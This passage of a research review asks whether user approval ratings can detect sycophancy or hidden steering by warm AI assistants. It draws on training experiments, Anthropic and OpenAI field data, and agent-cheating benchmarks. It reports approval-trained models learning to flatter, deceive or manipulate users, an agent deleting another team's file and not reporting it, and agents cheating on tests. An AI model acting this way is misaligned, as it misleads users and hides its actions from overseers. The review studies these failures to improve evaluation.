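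The side effects arose because users often give a heart as a farewell, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model with the high weight learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, sometimes in every answer. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These problems were easy to find because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye looks broken, but a friendly recommendation that serves someone else's interest would not.

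The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, which makes it another estimate of approval rather than a count of errors. The drop also doesn't prove that cheerfulness made answers worse, since devoting more of the training to hearts leaves less for helpfulness. Safety scores also fell in both heart-trained versions. The researchers noticed that the heart predictor gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely like being refused, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

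The social characters that Meta trained for its apps give weaker evidence of the same drift. Nie and colleagues report that over 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The best versions raised the number of people using the characters by 8.8% and how heavily they used them by up to 19.4%. But Meta refreshed its training data with each version and occasionally adjusted its guidelines for annotators, so the change in tone may reflect the company's choices as much as users' reactions.

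The characters also lost some ability. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. On general knowledge, it scored 79.5%, down from 83.6%. Public users' feedback can't have caused the drop, because this version was trained before the public launch, using annotators and internal testers. Specialising in social chat is enough to explain it, much like the mismatch Shi and colleagues describe.

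More recent work tries to make user feedback harder to exploit by using more kinds of it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) contrasts its method with that of Han and colleagues, which uses one yes-or-no reaction. In the newer method, a model predicts several user behaviours over different periods, and developers can reward some of them and penalise others. With the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, for instance, a developer might see hearts go up while fewer conversations continued. The extra signals would help less when a model steers users successfully, because a user who is pleased with a recommendation and unaware of the motive behind it may give a heart, continue the conversation and return the next day.

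### No experiment has trained on trust ratings and measured steering

The training experiments that used some form of approval as a reward cover different parts of the problem.

| Study | What training rewarded | Source of the reward | What researchers measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Convincing arguments; passing simple program tests | Real people's judgments for reading; an automatic stand-in for programming | Accuracy, and whether real people caught errors |
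| Williams and Carroll | Positive feedback | Simulated users | Manipulation and deception |
| Han and colleagues | Predicted hearts, with helpfulness and safety | Real users and annotators | Tone, hearts, helpfulness and safety |
| Nie and colleagues | Engaging answers | Annotators, with some signals from real users | Tone, usage and test scores |
| Shi and colleagues | Empathy, with smaller rewards for length and quality | A language model | Empathy, accuracy and honesty |

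In the preliminary run shown in the last row, Shi and colleagues trained a model with a reward for empathy instead of example answers. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty under pressure from 26% to 20%. They ran this once, on one small model, and didn't train a comparison model with a neutral reward, so distribution shift could have caused the drops here as well.

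None of these studies trained a model on people's ratings of how much they trusted it and then measured both its warmth and how much it steered them. Han and colleagues mention trust only as a possible future signal. Evidence from real people shows that training on approval can make a model more cheerful and its wrong answers more convincing. The evidence that such training teaches a model to manipulate its users comes from simulations. Neither kind of experiment has tested whether a warmer tone would help this manipulation succeed and so earn more reward.

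A direct test could reuse the bookshop setup from the experiment on sponsored recommendations, where a chatbot can push some books and researchers know which ones. They would train one model on real customers' trust ratings with its tone free to change, and another on the same kind of ratings with its tone held neutral. If the first model became warmer and also pushed sponsored books more than the second, warmth would have helped it get good trust ratings while steering customers. The raters couldn't yet know which books were sponsored, so the researchers would have to deceive them, though only about book recommendations.

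## Evidence from deployed assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have published evidence from ordinary use, where people bring their own problems to an assistant and choose whether to rate it, rather than from experiments in which researchers choose the topic and ask for ratings. Anthropic studied how users rated conversations with Claude that may have harmed them. OpenAI explained how a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users got through the company's checks.

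### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of what they call *disempowerment potential*:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for instance if Claude confirms that a neighbour is spying on them.
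- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision, for instance by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

They measured potential because a transcript seldom reveals what a user went on to do, or what the user really values.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Most of the risk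 was in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software.

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, for example by treating somebody's glances and choice of emojis as proof of hidden love. It rarely did so by making things up. Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it, so the beliefs tended to grow over the conversation.

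The classifier is a weak point when the cases are this rare. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same label 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, so this check doesn't show how often the model flags an ordinary conversation by mistake. If it wrongly found severe reality distortion in one conversation in two thousand, false alarms would make up most of the reported cases. The first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

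### How users rated these conversations

When Claude's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they also share the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the votes, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, though the paper shows these shares only in a chart, without exact figures.

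The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential (random sample) | Signs that it happened (random sample) | Thumbs-up share with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
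| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Well below average |

People who sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached sometimes came back upset. They wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me", and some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money as a result.

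The method partly explains why ratings seem to catch harmful actions and miss false beliefs. The classifier identifies a harmful action largely by the user's regret, and a user who is angry with Claude will probably click thumbs-down. It identifies a false belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The data still show that a developer can't count on thumbs-down votes to reveal that users have come away with false beliefs. The result for value judgments deserves little weight, because the researchers found no clear example when they developed that classifier and none in the random sample.

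Timing could also explain some of the higher approval of flagged conversations. The overall thumbs-up share rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially from about June 2025. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher. The average from June onwards was about 83%, so timing alone could put flagged conversations up to 3 points above the overall figure. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area but reported no comparison within months.

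Users who vote are also unusual. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, but in only 0.048% of the random sample that December. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline, since the rate among rated conversations had started to fall by the end of the period. But a twentyfold gap suggests that people are much more likely to vote on such conversations than on routine ones.

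Even so, these conversations are too rare to affect the average much. If all of those users in August had clicked thumbs-down, the month's thumbs-up share would have dropped by about 1 point at most. The share dropped by 2.3 points between August and September anyway.

### What a reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage disempowering answers. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

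Claude wrote 3,600 conversations ending in a request that invited a disempowering answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then selected the answer with the highest reward from larger and larger groups of these answers, which imitates stronger and stronger training. If the reward model penalised disempowering answers, fewer of them should have been selected as the groups grew, but their share hardly changed.

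Unlike users' votes, the reward model therefore didn't favor such answers, but it didn't discourage them either, so a model that already gave them would probably have kept doing so.

The paper's examples suggest many of these answers were harmless. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1pm asks the assistant to "just decide" for them. An answer that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.84. Another gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user, and scored −0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap would mean a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and it's hard to say the rater would be wrong. The researchers also noticed that their AI judge sometimes classified identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". The test may be better evidence of how users rate bossy answers than of how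 they rate flattering or false ones.

Anthropic has since reduced sycophancy without relying on users' approval. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship problems for training and had a copy of Claude grade the answers against Claude's constitution.

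The researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback buttons. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to this training. Even when a user mistakenly gives a sycophantic response a thumbs-up, the shared conversation can still be used as a test case.

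### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such test when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The earlier of the company's two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to improve the model's personality, but the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

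In its fuller account, from 2 May, OpenAI lists several changes it had combined in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

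This is the company's informed guess. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward while keeping everything else the same. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence that such a reward changes a model's manner, because Han and colleagues compared versions that gave the reward different weights.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the expert testers explicitly reported it and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

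OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

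User feedback thus contributed to the model's release and later to its withdrawal. The number of users may explain this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only 1% of them had found the flattery disturbing, that would have been five million people, enough for a loud public reaction. In an A/B test, the same 1% would have lowered the share of satisfied users by at most one percentage point, and a small gain among everyone else would have hidden the drop. Or people may have enjoyed the praise at first and then tired of it. OpenAI's accounts give no figures from the A/B test, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

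OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It promised to:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

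It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people get tired of flattery or regret following bad advice, but less when they act on false beliefs and stay satisfied, as some users in the Claude data did.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that consumer accounts lost access to the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

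These users wanted a version that OpenAI considered more balanced than the April update, which the company had withdrawn more than three months earlier. That version may still have been more agreeable than GPT-5. Their campaign is good evidence that some people value warmth highly, but weaker evidence that they want to be flattered.

OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from subscribers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They had said that they needed more time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. User approval can thus make an assistant warmer through product decisions as well as through RLHF. The controls also let developers compare ratings among people who chose the same tone.

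OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure understates its popularity, because people had to pay for access and select the model themselves. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to recreate the model.

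### Lowered guard or a liking for agreement

Field data can reveal events that are too rare to show up reliably in experiments. On average, we would expect only one severe case of action distortion in every three studies the size of the bookshop experiment, which had 2,000 people. Field data also include harms that no ethics board would let researchers cause, such as a ruined relationship. But researchers did not assign users to a warm or a neutral assistant, so differences between conversations may come from differences between the people who had them.

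That makes it hard to tell why users approved of harmful answers. A thumbs-up could mean that warmth made users less careful, so they missed problems they would otherwise have noticed, or that they liked being agreed with, as people in laboratory studies often do.

Anthropic's researchers lean towards the explanation that users like being agreed with. They write that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them with little resistance. In the later study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users who challenge an assistant are hardly off guard, but many of them seem to have been pressing it to take their side.

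People can ask for a verdict without wanting a false one, though. Some people with elaborate beliefs about persecution asked Claude "am I crazy?", which suggests that they still had doubts and wanted somebody to check. Claude's confident agreement may have settled those doubts. If so, their vigilance failed because Claude gave them a bad answer, and a cold "yes, they are following you" might have had the same effect.

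The regretted messages show that people can miss a problem when it matters and notice it later. The study didn't measure how warm Claude's answers were, so it can't connect this failure to warmth.

The closest measure to rapport in the data is attachment, such as treating Claude as a close friend or romantic partner. When users were more attached, conversations generally had more disempowerment potential, and a larger share of the conversations with that potential showed signs that the distortion had happened. We would expect this if rapport made people less cautious. But lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to become attached and to follow bad advice. Opus 4.5 also scored attachment and distortion from the same text, so an emotional conversation could have raised both scores.

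The GPT-4o update is, if anything, evidence that people can see through a warm manner when the flattery is crude, since the problem became obvious within days. We don't know whether the people who complained were similar to those who had approved of the model in the A/B test. The update also had no hidden aim, so the episode can't show whether users would have noticed a warm assistant quietly recommending a sponsor's product.

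Neither case demonstrates reduced vigilance. Anthropic could look for it in existing user votes by comparing the thumbs-up shares of warm and neutral responses in which Claude endorsed the same kind of false belief. Even a large difference would be ambiguous, because Claude may use a warmer tone with people who are already convinced, and users may reward the tone while still being just as able to spot the mistake.

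## Ways to check a warm model beyond user ratings

The votes on Claude and ChatGPT can't show whether warmth made users less careful or they just liked being agreed with. Developers can learn more by changing what users know when they rate an answer, or by measuring something other than ratings.

| Method | Problem it addresses | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for ratings after the outcome | Users approve of advice before they know how it turned out | An outcome that comes soon or that they can simulate |
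| Ask again after revealing the assistant's aim | Users don't know about a motive | A known aim, which usually means an experiment |
| Give the same advice in two tones | Tone and content both affect the rating | Careful wording and random assignment |
| Adjust votes for style | Style earns an answer extra votes | Many votes and a measure of style |
| Measure accuracy and decisions too | Users may trust bad advice | Questions with known answers |
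| Test behaviour directly | Users never see some bad behaviour | A separate test for each kind of behaviour |

### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested their proposal on chatbots that advised shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the details of three products, such as televisions. The shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it.

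During training, a larger language model played the customers and compared two conversations that had each led to a decision about what to buy. For ordinary RLHF, it chose the better conversation immediately, but for the new method it first learned from a simulated outcome whether the product had the feature. With immediate feedback, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while its counterpart trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

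Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two kinds of chatbot and rated their satisfaction after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers also scored each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

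| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the misleading chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, but their immediate ratings did not reflect this. The researchers found no significant correlation between those ratings and the quality of customers' decisions. With the more honest chatbot, people who made better decisions also tended to give higher immediate ratings.

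The chatbots ran on small models that are now old, and participants picked from set questions with prewritten answers. The study also didn't vary warmth. It shows that hindsight can correct ratings that bad advice has inflated, whatever the advice's tone.

Simulating outcomes takes fewer resources than waiting for them and avoids exposing people to real harm. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the model that predicts the outcome isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot. But the simulation does need facts. The shopping task supplied a list of product features, and nothing similar exists for questions such as whether to leave a partner. The method therefore suits purchases, bookings and code much better than personal advice.

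### Asking again once users know the aim

Some users object to being steered even when the outcome is fine, as did the people who gave up their books after learning how the chatbot had promoted them. A second rating, collected after users are told the assistant's aim, can record this objection. This works only when the developer knows the aim, usually because researchers planted it, so it can't detect a tendency the model picked up in training without anyone noticing.

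Revealing an assistant's instructions may also make people suspicious of good advice. A fair test would show users of an honest assistant its instructions too. If their ratings fell just as far, the drop would reflect discomfort with seeing instructions in general and would be little evidence of steering.

### The same advice in two tones

When researchers compare a warm and a neutral version of the same advice, they should show each person only one, chosen at random. Someone who sees both will realise that only the tone differs, but ordinary users can't make that comparison.

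Rewriting a response to change its warmth can accidentally change its content, such as by softening a warning. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models persuade each other, avoided this problem. It put the friendliness into small talk at the start, then used the same persuasive message in every condition. Researchers could do this with people by having them chat with a warm or a neutral assistant about their day, then giving everyone identical advice on another subject.

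If half of the participants get advice with a planted error, the same experiment can measure both how much warmth raises users' ratings and whether it makes them less likely to notice errors. But fixed advice suits short exchanges, and much of the concern about rapport involves conversations in which the user's replies shape what the assistant says next.

### Adjusting votes for style

Public leaderboards can't control what their voters see, so they correct for style afterwards. In the adjusted Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference in the models' strength plus the weighted difference in the answers' style. When Arena first adjusted for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

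*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Arena's sentiment control, in which a language model labelled each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones, though that figure doesn't adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer. In the full regression, length had a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for a very positive tone and −0.03 for a neutral one. Emojis had almost no effect.

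Adjusted scores don't always correct for tone. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method, adjusts only for length, headers, lists and bold text. Any adjusted score still includes whatever else influenced the voters, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French platform Compar:IA, warns against reading such a score as pure skill.

These corrections assume that a warm tone helps every answer equally. A developer could drop that assumption by having experts mark factual errors, then estimating separately how much an error hurts warm and neutral answers. Suppose an error lowers a neutral answer's log-odds of winning a vote by 1.0 and a warm answer's by only 0.3. An answer with an error would then beat one without an error 27% of the time if both were neutral and 43% of the time if both were equally warm. This would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show whether voters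 had missed the errors or forgiven them.

### Comparing trust with accuracy and decisions

An average trust rating can rise while the ratings become less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose users of a neutral assistant rate their trust at 5.2 out of 7 after correct answers and 4.4 after wrong ones, while users of a warm assistant give 5.5 and 5.3. The warm assistant has the higher average, but its users' trust is only 0.2 points lower after wrong answers, compared with 0.8 for the neutral one.

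The same subtraction works for decisions if developers measure the share of people who follow good advice minus the share who follow bad advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, this difference was 1 percentage point when students got no feedback on their adviser and 34 points when they did. Developers should report these differences next to the trust rating instead of combining them into one score, because high trust could then make up for low accuracy.

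This requires questions with known answers, which excludes much of the personal advice where warmth matters most. Naveed and Fain's test, in which they tell an assistant both sides of the same conflict, is a partial substitute. An assistant that regularly assures each person that they did nothing wrong is concerning, even if researchers don't know who was at fault.

### Testing behaviour that users never see

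When an AI agent does a task, its user may see only the result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A user who had asked for more space would have got it and might well have given the agent a thumbs-up.

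Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) publicly records how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. In its cheating test, agents work through 25 scenarios, and the share of runs in which they cheat ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also covers sycophancy and dark patterns (tactics that manipulate users), which are more relevant to the concern about warm models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns.

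Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but its results are imprecise. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour in conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 points on avoiding undesirable behaviour and by 15.9 points on showing desirable behaviour. Emotional support was a common strength and support for users' own learning was the weakest area, so a model can be good at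 comforting people and still do too much of their thinking for them.

Direct tests are the best protection against a charming model because they don't depend on users noticing problems. But they find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and a model may behave better if it detects a test. Neither benchmark compares a warm and a neutral version of the same model, so a developer who wants to know how warmth affects behaviour has to test both versions.

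### Whether AI judges escape the problem

AI judges don't get lonely or enjoy compliments as people do, but it may matter more that developers can give them information users lack. Without that information, an AI judge can make the same mistakes as a user. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from a language model that played the customer. Its immediate feedback taught the chatbots to make false claims, but its feedback was a better guide once it had information about what the product was really like.

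Language models may also respond to rapport. Buyl and colleagues had two copies of a model make friendly conversation for three turns each. One copy then argued against the other's usual answer to a question. On contentious yes-or-no questions, the small talk made the second copy about 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change its answer, averaged over three models. On questions about which of two politicians had done more good, the increase was 5 to 10 points. Instructing the first copy to offer compliments or show empathy made little difference compared with letting it chat freely.

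The models also answered a questionnaire about trust and played investment games. Across 24 ways of building trust, the correlations between stated trust and the behavioural measures ranged from −0.54 to 0.13. With so few data points, only two of the 15 correlations are large enough to comfortably rule out chance, and both are negative. A developer therefore can't use a model's stated trust in its partner to judge whether the model is easy to influence.

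These results are limited evidence about today's AI judges. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are well behind current ones. They also took part in the conversations, whereas a judge normally reads a finished transcript. The comparison models had no earlier conversation, so a conversation about a neutral topic, such as spreadsheets, might have had some of the same effect.

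Developers usually check AI judges by comparing them with people. In ImpactBench, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, measures how often a panel of AI judges prefers the same reply as most human raters. High agreement is reassuring when the human raters are right, but it can't reveal a bias toward warmth that they share with the AI judges. To test for that bias, developers would do better to give the judge the same correct and incorrect answers in a warm and a neutral tone and count how many errors it misses in each. They could also remove pleasantries before the judge reads an answer, as long as they kept any flattery it was supposed to catch.

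### What user ratings are good for

None of these methods can replace users' opinions. An accuracy test won't show that an assistant is rude, answers the wrong question or buries the useful part in background. Users know what they needed and whether they got it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see neutral answers as disengaged or unhelpful, especially in creative tasks. If so, part of what looks like a bias towards warmth is a reasonable complaint about low-effort answers.

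Users also notice some of the problems this kind of evaluation is meant to find. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 328 of them as sycophancy. The reports are unverified and come from sites with many technical users, such as GitHub and Hacker News.

Warmth can also be good in itself. A person who has just received a frightening diagnosis may want the facts delivered gently, and that gentleness is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve their decisions. A developer who removed warmth because some users might be too trusting would make the assistant less pleasant for everyone to protect a few. Developers also have their own interests, such as selling subscriptions or advertising, and ratings are one of the few ways users can push back.

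The charge of paternalism is strongest when users understand what they are choosing. Someone who asks for a cheerful assistant has chosen its tone, but hasn't agreed to let it hide a cheaper television from them. Their approval of a recommendation deserves much less weight if they would reject it once they knew the reason for it. The case is harder when a user knowingly wants an assistant that always takes their side. They may be entitled to that, as they would be with a friend, though it may harm the partner or colleague they are complaining about.

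Developers can sensibly let users' preferences decide the tone while judging accuracy and honesty by other means. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm partly do this, provided the developer checks that the assistant is equally accurate and honest at every setting.

### An evaluation plan for one warm model

Suppose a company wants to release a warm assistant that helps people choose a mobile phone plan, and intends to monitor it through satisfaction ratings. The company needs to find out whether the assistant behaves well, and whether the ratings would show if it steered users.

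For the ratings, the company recruits 4,000 people and randomly assigns them to four groups of 1,000. Two groups use the warm assistant and two use a version with a neutral tone. Everyone chats with their assistant for ten minutes, then asks for a plan that meets a set of requirements. In one warm and one neutral group, the assistant recommends the cheapest suitable plan. In the other two, it recommends a sponsor's plan that costs £5 a month more and offers nothing extra that the person needs. Each recommendation has the same wording in both tones. Participants can check it against a price list, so an attentive person could catch the steering. They also earn more if they choose the cheaper plan.

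The company then collects the following, in this order:

1. which plan each person chooses
2. how satisfied they are with the assistant, from 1 to 5
3. what they thought of the advice, in their own words, and only then whether the assistant seemed to favour any company
4. how satisfied they are after learning which plan was best and what instructions the assistant had.

People answer the open question first so that the direct question can't influence their answers. Reports of favouritism in the honest groups show how often people wrongly suspect it. At the end, the company pays everyone what they would have earned with the best choice.

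These invented results would count as a failure:

| Group | Chose the dearer plan | Satisfaction at first | Reported favouritism | Satisfaction after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest | 15% | 4.0 | 8% | 4.0 |
| Neutral, steering | 45% | 3.8 | 30% | 2.9 |
| Warm, honest | 15% | 4.2 | 8% | 4.2 |
| Warm, steering | 55% | 4.2 | 16% | 2.9 |

Steering lowers satisfaction with the neutral assistant by 0.2 points but doesn't lower satisfaction with the warm one, even though it changes more people's choices in the warm group. After subtracting false suspicions, 22% of people notice the neutral assistant's steering and 8% notice the warm one's. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, as they did in Liang and colleagues' study, groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.18 points between the two drops in satisfaction. They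 have the same chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 percentage points between the shares of people who notice the steering.

The company should write down its rule before it sees any data. The ratings fail as a check on the warm assistant if steering changes people's choices, lowers satisfaction clearly less than it does with a neutral tone, and goes unnoticed clearly more often. Other results would call for different responses:

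- If satisfaction drops less in the warm group but people notice just as much, they are forgiving the steering. Asking users directly about favouritism would then reveal more than a satisfaction rating.
- If steering doesn't lower satisfaction in either tone, the ratings are a poor check on any version, and a cooler tone won't fix them.
- If satisfaction drops more in the warm group, warmth has made people more alert, and the company has less reason to worry about its ratings.

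The researchers wrote the steering into this experiment, so it can't show whether the real assistant steers customers. To test that, the company gives the warm and neutral versions the same 2,000 customer questions with known answers, some from customers who are upset or mistaken. It also runs shopping conversations in which the assistant's background information mentions that a sponsor pays for sales but doesn't tell the assistant to favour that sponsor. Regardless of its satisfaction ratings, the warm version fails if its error rate is at least 3 percentage points higher than the neutral version's, or if it recommends the sponsor's plan more often than the neutral version does when a cheaper plan would do.

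Ten minutes of conversation is too short to test rapport. The company could assign another group of volunteers to use either the warm or the neutral version as they normally would for three weeks before asking it about phone plans. It should also repeat the experiment after each round of training on user feedback, using recommendations that the newly trained model wrote. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a new version can fail even if the previous one passed.
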